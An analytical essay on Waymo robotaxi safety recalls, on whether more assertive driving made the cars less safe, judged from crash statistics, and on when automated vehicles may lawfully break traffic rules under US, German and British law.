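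Those measures didn't prevent seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area from driving between the cones that marked a lane closure and into freeway lanes with active construction a month later, on 18 May. According to Waymo's filing, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone.

The words "and/or" leave the cause open, and it may have differed among the seven cars. The filing doesn't name the other hazards, but they could include a slow vehicle ahead or one merging from the side. If the software recognised the closure and steered through the cones to avoid such a vehicle, it made the same kind of mistake as with the school buses, giving one danger too much weight relative to another. If it didn't recognise the closure, it would have treated the space between the cones as open road.

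Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS San Francisco that his robotaxi sped up near construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, during a trip in May, according to WCBI's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He thought that he and his fiancée were going to die. It is unclear whether his car was one of the seven. It may have accelerated to escape something, or it may have failed to detect that it should slow down.

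Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The remedy, which reached all 3,871 vehicles by 29 June, addresses both possible causes by improving the software's recognition of construction zones and giving them more priority over other freeway hazards. The software also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which protects workers before the zone is confirmed. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with about 34 metres from 45 mph. However, a false alarm will slow the car in fast traffic, where the driver behind may not expect it.

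The problem came back in October and November 2026, when further incidents led to a ban from California's freeways and to another recall, 26E086.

### An officer out of sight

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed recall 26E087, which concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall applies to 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

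The only detailed account of the crash behind the recall is in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an informal summary of the filing on a car-news site. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. It adds that Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

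The car had recognised the officer's signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was hidden. A human driver would remember the signal, but software needs a rule for how long to keep following it. If the instruction lapses as soon as the officer is out of view, the car can drive on when a lorry passes between them, and if it never lapses, the car may stay stopped after the officer has left. Two months before the crash, Austin's police and firefighters had met the opposite failure when they couldn't wave a queue of Waymo cars through a junction.

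Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that such cases are hard because police at a junction suspend the usual rules and drivers have to work out what the officers want. That explains why hand signals are difficult in general, but in this crash the car had interpreted the officer's directions correctly and needed only to stay where it was.

### Were the cars too assertive?

The table sorts the cases by cause.

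| Case | Cause | Evidence of excessive assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 12 citations, September to November 2025 | Wrong prediction combined with wrong priorities | Partial |
| School buses before the August release, and most of those after the fix | Not published | Unknown |
| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Human error by a remote agent | None |
| Six cars past ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Missed recognition | None |
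| Seven cars between cones in the Bay Area, 18 May 2026 | Wrong priorities, missed recognition or both | Possible |
| Collision at a junction directed by police, 8 May 2026 | Failure to keep track of a recognised instruction | Weak |

Futurism linked the school-bus dispute to Waymo's effort to make its cars drive more aggressively. The timing is consistent with this, since the August release came out while the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". But the recall filing doesn't mention that effort, and a new prediction method may or may not have been part of it.

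Beside the school bus, the software moved the car to make way for somebody else. That is closer to misplaced courtesy than to ordinary assertiveness, in which a car takes a turn that somebody else might want, but the danger to a child crossing the road is the same. Waymo had let the aim of not obstructing a bus outweigh a legal duty to stay stopped, and to that extent the criticism is fair. If a similar ranking of priorities sent cars between the cones in May, the criticism applies there too.

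That explanation fits the other cases poorly. In the January case, the Waymo car was more cautious than the five other vehicles that passed the bus, until an agent told it to go. The cars in Phoenix missed the signs. The car at the police-controlled junction might not have moved if its software had required more certainty, but its main fault was failing to retain an instruction. Making all these cars more cautious in traffic, with longer gaps and wider clearances, would probably have prevented few of the violations.

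The unexplained school-bus incidents could still change this assessment. NHTSA has asked Waymo to identify the software version in each incident up to December 2025 and to explain what the ADS decided and why. Similar information about the later incidents would show whether the software still sometimes prioritizes keeping out of the way over stopping for children.

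## Has more assertive driving made robotaxis less safe?

Waymo's published crash rates don't show that its cars became more dangerous as they became more assertive. Injury crashes per mile seem, if anything, to have fallen slightly since early 2025. But other drivers cause most of these crashes, so a considerable rise in the few that Waymo's own driving causes might not be visible in the totals. Serious crashes are so rare that even a doubling of their rate could go unnoticed for years.

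### Crash rates against human drivers

The latest edition of Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports each reduction in crashes as both a number and a percentage, and the counts in the table were calculated from those two figures. The intervals were calculated from the counts using a Poisson method, as Waymo does for its own charts.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo rate per 100 million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction |
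|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.2) | 21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 29 (23 to 37) | 161 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 67 (58 to 78) | 377 | 82% |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers and others that covers the first 56.7 million miles. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents how people actually drive rather than how well they could. It covers surface streets only, and Waymo can't adjust it for time of day. The count of three serious crashes could rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

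The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, checked the comparison in a different way. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read federal reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car, over about 50 million miles up to December 2024. That is 128 per 100 million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 406 (95% interval 60% to 75%). The mileage data still came from Waymo, since no other company publishes enough of its own.

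The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo said that crowded streets made assertive driving necessary. Waymo puts human drivers' injury-crash rate there at 671 per 100 million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 127. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the difference. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's benchmark and about 75% fewer than Teoh and colleagues' benchmark. For all crashes worth reporting to the police, Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% reduction in San Francisco.

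Insurance claims are consistent with the crash data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covers 25.3 million miles. Waymo's property damage claims were 88% below those for human drivers, and its bodily injury claims were 92% below. Because these are liability claims, they measure the harm Waymo was responsible for more closely than crash counts do.

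The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) shows a much steeper drop, from about 57 reported crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. These figures are a poor measure of how the driving changed, because in June 2025 NHTSA raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable, which removed many light bumps from the later figures. The 2023 figure is also doubtful. Waymo's driverless cars covered 9.1 million miles that year, so 57 per million would mean about 520 crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 224 in 2023 for all companies together, after removing incidents such as those on private land. The newspaper may have counted crashes with test drivers on board but divided them by driverless miles only.

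### Before and after the change

None of these analyses compares Waymo's driving before and after it became more assertive. Waymo pools data from all its software releases because, it says, splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part. It adds that shorter periods could be studied as the mileage grows. Outsiders can't easily split the data themselves, because the federal crash reports use only three broad labels for software versions.

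Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's crash rate fell from 175 per 100 million miles in 2023 to 118 in 2024, and from 244 to 141 in San Francisco. The overall fall could be due to chance, since it is based on 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, and the 95% interval runs from a 62% fall to an 18% rise. The data also stop at the end of 2024, before most of the reports of bolder driving.

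Successive editions of Waymo's figures allow a rough comparison that extends further. Waymo told Claims Journal for *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that its cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, a total the fleet reached in early 2025. By December 2025, Waymo reported 544 fewer injury crashes over 170.7 million miles, a reduction of 82%. Subtracting each edition's totals from the next gives figures for three periods.

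| Period | Miles | Waymo injury crashes | Rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to early 2025 | 56.7 million | about 46 | about 80 |
| Rest of 2025 | 114.0 million | about 73 | about 64 |
| January to June 2026 | 100.6 million | about 64 | about 64 |

The first row assumes the human benchmark was close to its present level at the time. Waymo also revises its data and methods between editions, so differences of a few crashes mean little. Even so, a large rise in injuries would have shown up here, and none did, but a smaller one might have gone undetected. The 95% interval for the change between the last two rows runs from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 39%.

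### What the totals can hide

A fleet's average injury rate can change even if no car drives differently. Waymo's injury rate is 56 per 100 million miles in Phoenix and 86 in Los Angeles. At those rates, a fleet that drove 70% of its miles in Phoenix and 30% in Los Angeles would average 65. If the shares were reversed, it would average 77, which is 18% higher. Waymo's driving has shifted away from Phoenix, which supplied 71% of its driverless miles in 2023 and 52% in 2024, and that share has kept falling as service in other cities has grown.

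Waymo's cars also began carrying passengers on freeways, but the hub compares only crashes on surface streets, so a misjudged merge at 65 mph wouldn't affect its rates. Every release combines many changes. If better detection of cyclists prevented 20% of injury crashes while more assertive turns added 10%, the total would fall by 12%, hiding the harm from the turns.

Crashes that other people cause also make it harder to see how assertive driving affects safety. In *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. It found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo car from behind in 48 of them. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo car was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, so its assertiveness could hardly have mattered.

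Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. If bolder driving had doubled those 10 crashes and left the rest unchanged, the total would have risen by 16%, to 74, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

The kinds of crash that taking gaps too boldly would cause are better evidence. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections up to June 2026, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. Only two of the 15 were added between the March and June editions, over about 50 million miles. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. These figures suggest that gross misjudgments are rare, but two crashes in a quarter are too few to establish a trend.

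### How large a rise could go unseen?

At the current rate, Waymo should expect 1.1 serious crashes in 100 million miles, roughly the distance its fleet drove in the first half of 2026. By chance alone, one in three such periods would have no serious crashes, and one in ten would have three or more. An analyst who wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore have to see at least four in one period before concluding that the rate had risen.

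If the true rate doubled to 2.2, the chance of seeing four or more serious crashes would be only 18%, so the analyst would probably miss the change. If the rate tripled, the chance would be 42%. The rate would have to rise fivefold before the analyst had an 80% chance of noticing. The table applies the same test to the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Expected in 100 million miles | Rise with an 80% chance of detection |
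|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 1.1 | About fivefold |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 29 | About 50% |
| Any injury | 67 | About a third |

An analyst would need around 800 million miles, or about four years of driving at the pace of early 2026, to have the same chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of serious crashes. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats the old rate as known. With only three crashes, the old rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles, so nobody knows precisely what double that rate would be.

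Deaths are even rarer, and Waymo doesn't report them separately because it hasn't driven enough miles to distinguish its death rate from that of human drivers. The comparison with human drivers on serious crashes still holds. The gap between three crashes and 58 is too wide to be explained by chance, and even if Waymo's rate doubled, it would be about a tenth of the human rate.

### The safety-progress frontier

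A car can become more assertive because its makers accept more risk or because its predictions improve. The difference can be described using the safety-progress frontier, which is the best safety a given system can achieve at each level of progress through traffic. Making the car more assertive without changing anything else moves it along the frontier, so it makes more progress but is less safe. Better perception or prediction shifts the frontier itself, so the car can make more progress and also be safer.

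For example, suppose the software gives each encounter a danger score and stops the car when the score passes a cut-off. The scores for harmless encounters and for real conflicts form two bell curves that overlap slightly. The peaks are four standard deviations apart in the old system, and an update widens the gap to five.

| System and setting | Needless stops per 100 harmless encounters | Missed conflicts per 10,000 real ones |
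|---|---|---|
| Old system, cautious | 10 | 33 |
| Old system, assertive | 5 | 93 |
| Updated system, assertive | 5 | 4 |
| Updated system, cautious | 10 | 1 |

Halving the old system's needless stops nearly triples the conflicts it misses. If the update arrives at the same time, the car makes half as many needless stops as before and misses far fewer conflicts, so passengers get a faster ride and crashes fall.

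But if the updated car had kept the old, cautious rate of needless stops, it would have missed one conflict instead of four. So the assertive car is much safer than its predecessor but less safe than it could have been. Falling crash rates show only the improvement. David Margines of Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that the company had found no trade-off between assertiveness and safety. He may have been right, but the public crash data would look much the same if there were a trade-off and better software had outweighed it.

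A very cautious car may also be below its frontier. If its hesitation confuses other drivers or its needless braking gets it hit from behind, driving somewhat more boldly can improve both safety and progress, even with the same sensors and predictions. Once hesitation no longer causes crashes, making more progress makes the car somewhat less safe.

### Measures that could show a change sooner

Crashes are so rare that a change in their rate takes a long time to detect. Near misses are much more common. An analyst might count every time two road users pass through the same point less than a second apart. If there were 1,000 such events for every injury crash (an invented ratio), Waymo's fleet would record about 670 in every million miles. The fleet drives that far in about two days, so a 10% rise would be noticeable within a week.

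Kris Kusano, who oversees safety data research at Waymo, told the Los Angeles Times that the company looks at "every crash, every close call". Waymo's safety hub doesn't include the close calls. Counting them could mislead, because a car that predicts well can pass closer to others without adding much risk. A more assertive update would then increase close calls without a proportional increase in crashes.

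Hard braking is easy to record, but few figures are public. NHTSA's closing report on Cruise gives 7,632 hard-braking events but not the mileage needed to calculate a rate. A low count doesn't always mean safer driving. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking would have reduced hard stops, but it also made the test cars slower to respond to real hazards. An assertive car may also brake less while making other drivers brake more. Its sensors could measure how sharply nearby drivers slow down, which would be more informative about a merge than the robotaxi's own braking.

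Traffic violations per mile would show whether bolder cars also break more rules, but the public record consists of recalls, citations and complaints, which depend on who was watching. If California police issue more notices now that the state lets them cite driverless cars, the count will rise even if the cars drive as before. Miles are also often the wrong denominator, because for school buses the useful rate is violations per stopped bus. A simple total would also count passing a stopped school bus the same as crossing a lane line beside a parked van.

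Time spent blocking traffic measures the intended benefit of assertive driving. The details of California's stoppage events are confidential, and one power cut can add more events to a simple count than months of ordinary hesitation. The count also leaves out stops of under two minutes, including the delays at junctions that most annoy the drivers behind. A fall in blocking time can't show by itself that an update was worthwhile, because a reckless car would also spend little time blocking traffic.

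In 2018, RAND, an American research institute, proposed a broader measure called "roadmanship". It covers whether a vehicle avoids creating hazards for others and responds well to the hazards they create, whoever is legally at fault. A robotaxi would do badly on this measure if it stopped for no reason in a fast lane or forced a cyclist to swerve. The swerve would count against it even if they didn't collide and the robotaxi had the right of way.

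RAND proposed roadmanship as a concept that still needed work, and Waymo's hub has no score for it. Calculating one would first require deciding how much room each road user should have. Edging forward at a four-way stop would look like creating a hazard if the margin were generous, but like ordinary negotiation if it were tight. A company that chose its own margins could raise its score without changing how its cars drive.

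## Should automated vehicles ever break traffic laws?

An automated vehicle should break a traffic rule when that is the only way to avoid injuring someone, and courts already excuse human drivers who do this. The case for breaking a rule is much weaker when it would only save time. If a breach is common and harmless, legislators can make it legal. That is better than letting each company decide which rules its fleet will follow.

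Four situations need separate treatment. Two rules may conflict, so the car has to break one. Obeying a rule may be dangerous in an emergency. Breaking a rule harmlessly may keep traffic moving. Human drivers may break a rule, such as the speed limit, so routinely that a car obeying it gets in their way.

### The truck and the double yellow line

Waymo's Chris Ludwick says traffic rules conflict when a car is stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, because drivers mustn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic. Bindley reported that Waymo's cars now cross the line, as a human driver would.

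California's statutes give little support to the idea that these rules conflict. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21460* (2024) lets a driver cross double yellow lines to turn left, to make a lawful U-turn or where signs have moved the centre of the road, but it lists no exception for getting round a truck. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* also lists an exception where construction or other signs direct drivers to the other side of the road because theirs is closed or blocked, but there is rarely such a sign for a delivery truck.

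The ban on obstructing traffic has a broader exception. Section 22400, as reproduced by FindLaw, allows a stop that is "necessary for safe operation or in compliance with law". On a plain reading, a car that waits behind the truck because it may not cross the line has stopped in compliance with law and breaks neither rule, although a court might disagree.

Ludwick's example is therefore better described as a harmless breach that keeps traffic moving, though it may be legal elsewhere. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that if a traffic code lets drivers enter the opposing lane to avoid an obstruction, engineers may program a car to treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when that is reasonably safe. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the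 road is clear.

Real conflicts between traffic rules do occur, such as when an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting at a red light, or can't pass on a narrow street unless the car mounts the kerb. Legislators can settle many of these conflicts in advance by giving one rule priority, so that a car following it doesn't break the law. For example, the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state laws, bans stopping in an intersection or crosswalk except when necessary to avoid a conflict with other traffic.

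### What counts as an emergency?

American courts can excuse a driver who broke a traffic rule out of necessity. D'Amato and colleagues cite a 1987 California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Florida allows this defense only if the driver reasonably believed there was a danger of significant harm that they had not intentionally caused. The danger must have been real and imminent, with no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused.

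Swerving across an empty lane to miss a cyclist would probably meet these conditions. Passing the delivery truck would not, because nobody is in danger and the car can wait. Swerving into a lane hidden from the car's sensors could also fail them, because the driver can't show that the swerve avoided more harm than it risked.

A human driver uses this defence after the event, by admitting the breach and leaving a judge or jury to decide whether it was justified. Engineers have to write the test beforehand. In the version from D'Amato and colleagues, the car may set a specific rule aside only if all of these hold:

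- it has to do so to avoid or lessen an imminent collision;
- no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision;
- it predicts greater harm from obeying the rule;
- it doesn't breach its duty of care to another road user.

A car could therefore exceed the speed limit to escape a side impact that braking wouldn't prevent. It couldn't swerve into a cyclist to save two pedestrians, because the cyclist is also owed care. The method avoids comparing the value of people's lives, but the car will sometimes have a worse crash than it could have had.

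An expert group advising the European Commission also accepted that safety can justify breaking a traffic rule. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), it described traffic rules as a means to road safety and suggested three ways of dealing with a rule that conflicts with that aim. Legislators can change the rule, the car can hand the decision to a human, or the car can break the rule, with an explanation afterwards for the courts to judge. The group ruled out comfort and efficiency as justifications. By that standard, a Waymo car in California should stay behind the truck until legislators change the rule, unless waiting endangers somebody, such as a patient in an ambulance behind it.

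### Speeding with the flow

In August 2014, Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving project, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when the traffic around them was speeding. He thought driving more slowly could be dangerous.

Some organisations later made the same argument to the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on changing the law. Its consultation on automated vehicles received 178 responses, including some from manufacturers and police forces. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) reviewed the published responses in *Ethics of automated vehicles*. Some respondents thought that a car keeping strictly to the speed limit would frustrate other drivers and provoke unsafe overtaking. They wanted a small tolerance, but none of them supported driving much faster than the limit.

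Others replied that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the new limit. They added that police tolerate slight speeding because older speedometers were inaccurate and people's attention lapses, and that neither reason applies to a computer that measures its speed continuously.

A 10 mph allowance over the speed limit is hard to defend on city streets. If one car is travelling at the 35 mph limit and another at 45 mph, and both brake equally hard at the same point for a pedestrian, the faster car is still moving at 28 mph when it reaches the spot where the slower one stops. The argument for keeping up with traffic is stronger on a freeway, where pedestrians are rare and slow vehicles cause more trouble. But driving at 75 mph instead of 65 saves only 37 seconds over five miles, and a slower car can usually keep to the right.

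Reed and colleagues also stress that other drivers must be able to predict what an automated vehicle will do. They cite Noah Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thought the likely cause was where and when the cars stopped at intersections, so the finding isn't evidence for allowing them to speed. Newer data from Waymo suggest a much smaller difference in serious crashes.

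Brief speeding is easier to justify. A car might speed up to finish overtaking when an oncoming vehicle appears, or slow down gradually after a sign with a lower limit so that the driver behind has time to react. Some respondents suggested a maximum of five or ten seconds. Critics answered that a car that needs to speed to finish overtaking shouldn't have started. They are probably right about planning, but a car already in the oncoming lane still has to get out of the way.

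Tesla's engineers copied the common human habit of rolling stops into software, and the company withdrew the feature after meeting NHTSA. The number of people who break a rule doesn't show whether breaking it is safe, but it does suggest that legislators should check whether the rule still makes sense.

### How strong are the objections to exceptions?

One objection is that a fleet repeats every breach many times. Suppose a Waymo crosses a double yellow line to pass a truck on one in 50 of the company's 500,000 weekly rides, or 10,000 times a week. If one crossing in a million led to a head-on crash, the fleet would have such a crash about every two years.

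Human drivers making the same trips in the same way would have just as many crashes, so repetition alone doesn't make the practice worse. The greater danger is a mistake that all the cars share. If a software update made them misjudge the speed of oncoming traffic and raised the risk to one in 10,000, there would be about one crash a week until the company noticed.

A second objection is that private companies would be rewriting public rules. Suppose a city lowers a speed limit from 30 to 25 mph. Cars that obey speed limits slow down as soon as their maps or cameras register the change. Cars allowed to exceed the limit by up to 10 mph to keep up with traffic may still drive at 35 mph, faster than the old limit. D'Amato and colleagues similarly argue for strict compliance because it lets legislators change how automated vehicles drive by changing the law, which works less reliably with people.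 A developer that thinks a rule slows traffic without making anyone safer should take this up with the regulator.

Reed and colleagues propose a different way to keep public control. Elected legislators would consult the public and then define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores how good or bad each outcome is. The car would choose the action with the best score. Companies could still give their cars different driving styles within the limits of the formula. The five researchers, one of whom worked for Jaguar Land Rover, report that developers want such guidance.

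This would make politicians answerable for the trade-offs, but it would be hard, because a legislature would have to set exact numbers for every kind of street despite disagreements like those in the consultation. Respondents couldn't agree on speeding or on when a car may mount the kerb. Most accepted mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third to keep traffic flowing.

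Errors of judgement are a more serious problem for emergency exceptions because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car needs to swerve over a solid line once in a million miles, but its software also wrongly detects such a need once in 100,000 miles. Ten of every eleven swerves will then be mistakes. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses partly because the software wrongly judged that they were in the way.

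Engineers can limit the harm by attaching conditions to the exception. If the car may cross the line only when it can see that the opposing lane is empty, a false alarm leads to a needless swerve rather than a head-on crash. Respondents to the British consultation suggested similar conditions for mounting the kerb, such as driving at walking pace and checking first that the pavement is clear. They also said the car should not frighten people, for example by driving close to someone sitting outside a café. None of these conditions would protect a person the car fails to see.

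The last objection is that nobody would hold the companies to account. Human drivers get away with most minor breaches because no police officer sees them. An automated vehicle records its own speed and position, so in principle an investigator could find every breach. Reed and colleagues ask whether prosecutors should then bring a charge for each one, which could overwhelm the courts. So far the companies have shared few of these records unless a regulator demanded them.

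### A worked example with ranked rules

Censi and colleagues rank rules in what they call rulebooks, which can encode an exception without listing every situation in which it applies. The planner compares trajectories on the highest-ranked rule and moves to the next one only if the trajectories tie.

Suppose a robotaxi is behind a delivery truck that will stay for five minutes, on a street with a double yellow line. One car is approaching in the opposing lane. The robotaxi has three options:

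| Option | Makes the oncoming driver brake | Delay to an ambulance behind, if there is one | Time over the line | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | No | 300 seconds | 0 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Cross at once | Yes | 0 seconds | 4 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then cross | No | 15 seconds | 4 seconds | 15 seconds |

Engineers could rank the rules from most to least important: don't make an oncoming driver brake, don't delay an ambulance, don't cross the line, don't wait. If there is no ambulance, the robotaxi stays behind the truck, because not crossing the line ranks above not waiting. If an ambulance is behind it, the robotaxi lets the oncoming car pass and then crosses.

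To get the behaviour that Ludwick described, the engineers could put "don't wait" above "don't cross the line". The robotaxi would then cross even without an ambulance, but it would also cross to save a single second. The engineers could fix this by counting only waiting time beyond 60 seconds. If the truck were going to leave in 40 seconds, waiting and crossing would both score zero for delay, and the rule about the line would keep the robotaxi in its lane.

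A weighted sum might instead give 10 penalty points for each second over the line and 1 for each second of waiting. Crossing after the oncoming car has passed would then add 55 points, so the robotaxi would cross whenever it expected to wait more than 55 seconds. The two methods give nearly the same result here, but under a weighted sum a long enough delay could also outweigh making the oncoming driver brake, unless the engineers gave that a very high penalty.

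The planner's choice also depends on how violations are scored. For speeding, Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time above the limit by the largest excess. Driving 10 km/h over the limit for six seconds scores 60, while driving 5 km/h over for 20 seconds scores 100. The planner would choose the shorter violation, much like the respondents who suggested a time limit of five or ten seconds. Google's allowance would amount to a score of zero up to 10 mph over the limit, so the speeding rule would give the car no reason to drive slower than that.

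A ranking can also leave some pairs of rules unordered. Censi and colleagues would ideally like national regulations to set the main priorities after public debate and developers to fill in the rest. They prove that developers can't reverse any preference between outcomes fixed by the original rulebook if they only rank unordered rules, combine rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom. A state could therefore require that "don't cross the line" rank above "don't wait", and a company that made only these kinds of changes couldn't undo that choice. The state would still have to check how the company measures each violation, because a car that fails to detect the oncoming driver would record no violation.

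A ranking can also put avoiding legal blame ahead of avoiding harm. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can no longer stop for an obstacle in its lane and can avoid it only by swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Because the swerve would make the car responsible for the crash, a rule against at-fault crashes makes it hit the obstacle instead. That is sensible if the obstacle is a box, but if hitting it would do more harm than hitting the oncoming vehicle, the ranking protects the company from blame at the expense of people's safety.

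### Why is assertive driving a permission?

Deontic logic lets engineers check what a set of duties and permissions implies. In the ordinary logic of software verification, anything necessarily true is also true, but a duty can go unmet. A car that ought to stop may fail to, and engineers still need to work out what it should do next.

If O(A) means that the car has a duty to bring about A, then permission is defined as

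P(A) = not O(not A).

A car may do A if it has no duty to prevent A. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat assertive driving as this kind of permission. For example, a car driving conservatively waits to change lanes until other drivers give it the right of way. The car is permitted to go without waiting, as long as it fulfils its other duties, but it has no duty to do so.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also show how a reasonable-sounding rule can go wrong when written as a formula. Suppose every car has a duty never to take a right of way that others haven't granted. If a car slides on a wet road and can't avoid entering the junction, it can satisfy the rule only if everyone else has granted it the right of way. Under the logic, the sliding car then has a duty to make the others yield, which is absurd. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rewrote the rule so that a car must not proceed unless it has been granted the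 right of way. They added a duty for the whole group of cars to grant it to someone, since otherwise four cars at a four-way stop could all wait for ever without breaking a rule.

Legalizing a maneuver doesn't ensure that robotaxis will make it. If California changed its law to let drivers cross the line around a stopped truck, a robotaxi that crossed would be protected from blame, but an overcautious one could still sit behind the truck for an hour. A city that wants the street clear also needs a duty not to obstruct it, and someone to enforce that duty.

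### Germany's supervisor and Britain's careful driver

Germany requires a person to decide whether an automated vehicle may break a traffic rule to continue its journey. Under the 2021 amendments to its Road Traffic Act, a vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must enter a minimal risk condition. It then sends data and a proposed manoeuvre to a person called the technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. If a manoeuvre from the supervisor would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must remain in a minimal risk condition.

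This is close to the expert group's option of handing the decision to a human. It suits the delivery truck case because the car has already stopped and the supervisor has time to look. The labour cost could be modest, since 10,000 one-minute requests a week would take 167 hours, the working week of about four people. But requests may all arrive at once, as they did during San Francisco's power cut.

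The German procedure can't help in an emergency two seconds away. For such emergencies, the law separately requires the vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. The expert group warned against leaving a decision to a human operator who lacks the time or information to make it responsibly. A supervisor can be wrong even when there is enough time, as Waymo's remote agent was about a school bus in Austin.

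Britain sets a standard for the vehicle's driving as a whole. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally, and it defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Parliament therefore accepted that these vehicles will sometimes break a rule. The Act also requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government asked for evidence on these principles in June 2025.

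The standard of the "careful and competent driver" comes from older British law. Reed and colleagues explain that people commit careless driving if they fall below what would be expected of such a driver, and dangerous driving if they fall far below it and the danger would be obvious. A careful driver would wait for the oncoming car to pass and then go round the truck, which the Highway Code already allows. Google's speed allowance fits the standard poorly, because a driver who plans to exceed the limit whenever others do is hard to describe as careful, and a fleet programmed to do so has more than a low risk of infractions.

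The British approach can also treat overcaution as a fault, because a driver who inconveniences other people may be guilty of driving without reasonable consideration. But it is vague, so a developer can't calculate what a careful and competent driver would do in every situation, and may not learn whether its judgement was acceptable until a regulator or court has considered it. Germany's procedure gives a clearer answer before the manoeuvre, but the car has to stop first.

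Research with the British public suggests that people want self-driving vehicles to obey road rules, except when doing so would cause more harm. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, which paid for a project led by Reed's consultancy, reports that workshop participants strongly suggested the vehicles must always obey the rules. But when a survey asked about a choice between breaking a rule and causing an injury, respondents preferred to minimise harm. The project also found that people didn't want the vehicles to take risks to save time. These views support letting the vehicles break a rule to prevent injury, but not for convenience.

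### What does a breach cost the operator?

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV reviews each incident and decides what the company has to fix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. If the company doesn't correct the problem or keeps breaking the rules, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit.

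The notices carry no fines or licence points. In Popular Science, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith calls this an "indirect mechanism" of enforcement. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compares it to how regulators deal with a power plant that exceeds its pollution permit. Regulators record the violations, press the operator to change, and can eventually shut the plant down.

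This could work better than fines. A ticket for a few hundred dollars means little to Waymo, whereas the DMV's order taking its cars off California's freeways stopped a whole category of trips. But the DMV has to choose to act, and a single notice may have no consequences for the company. It is too early to judge how much weight the department will give the notices.

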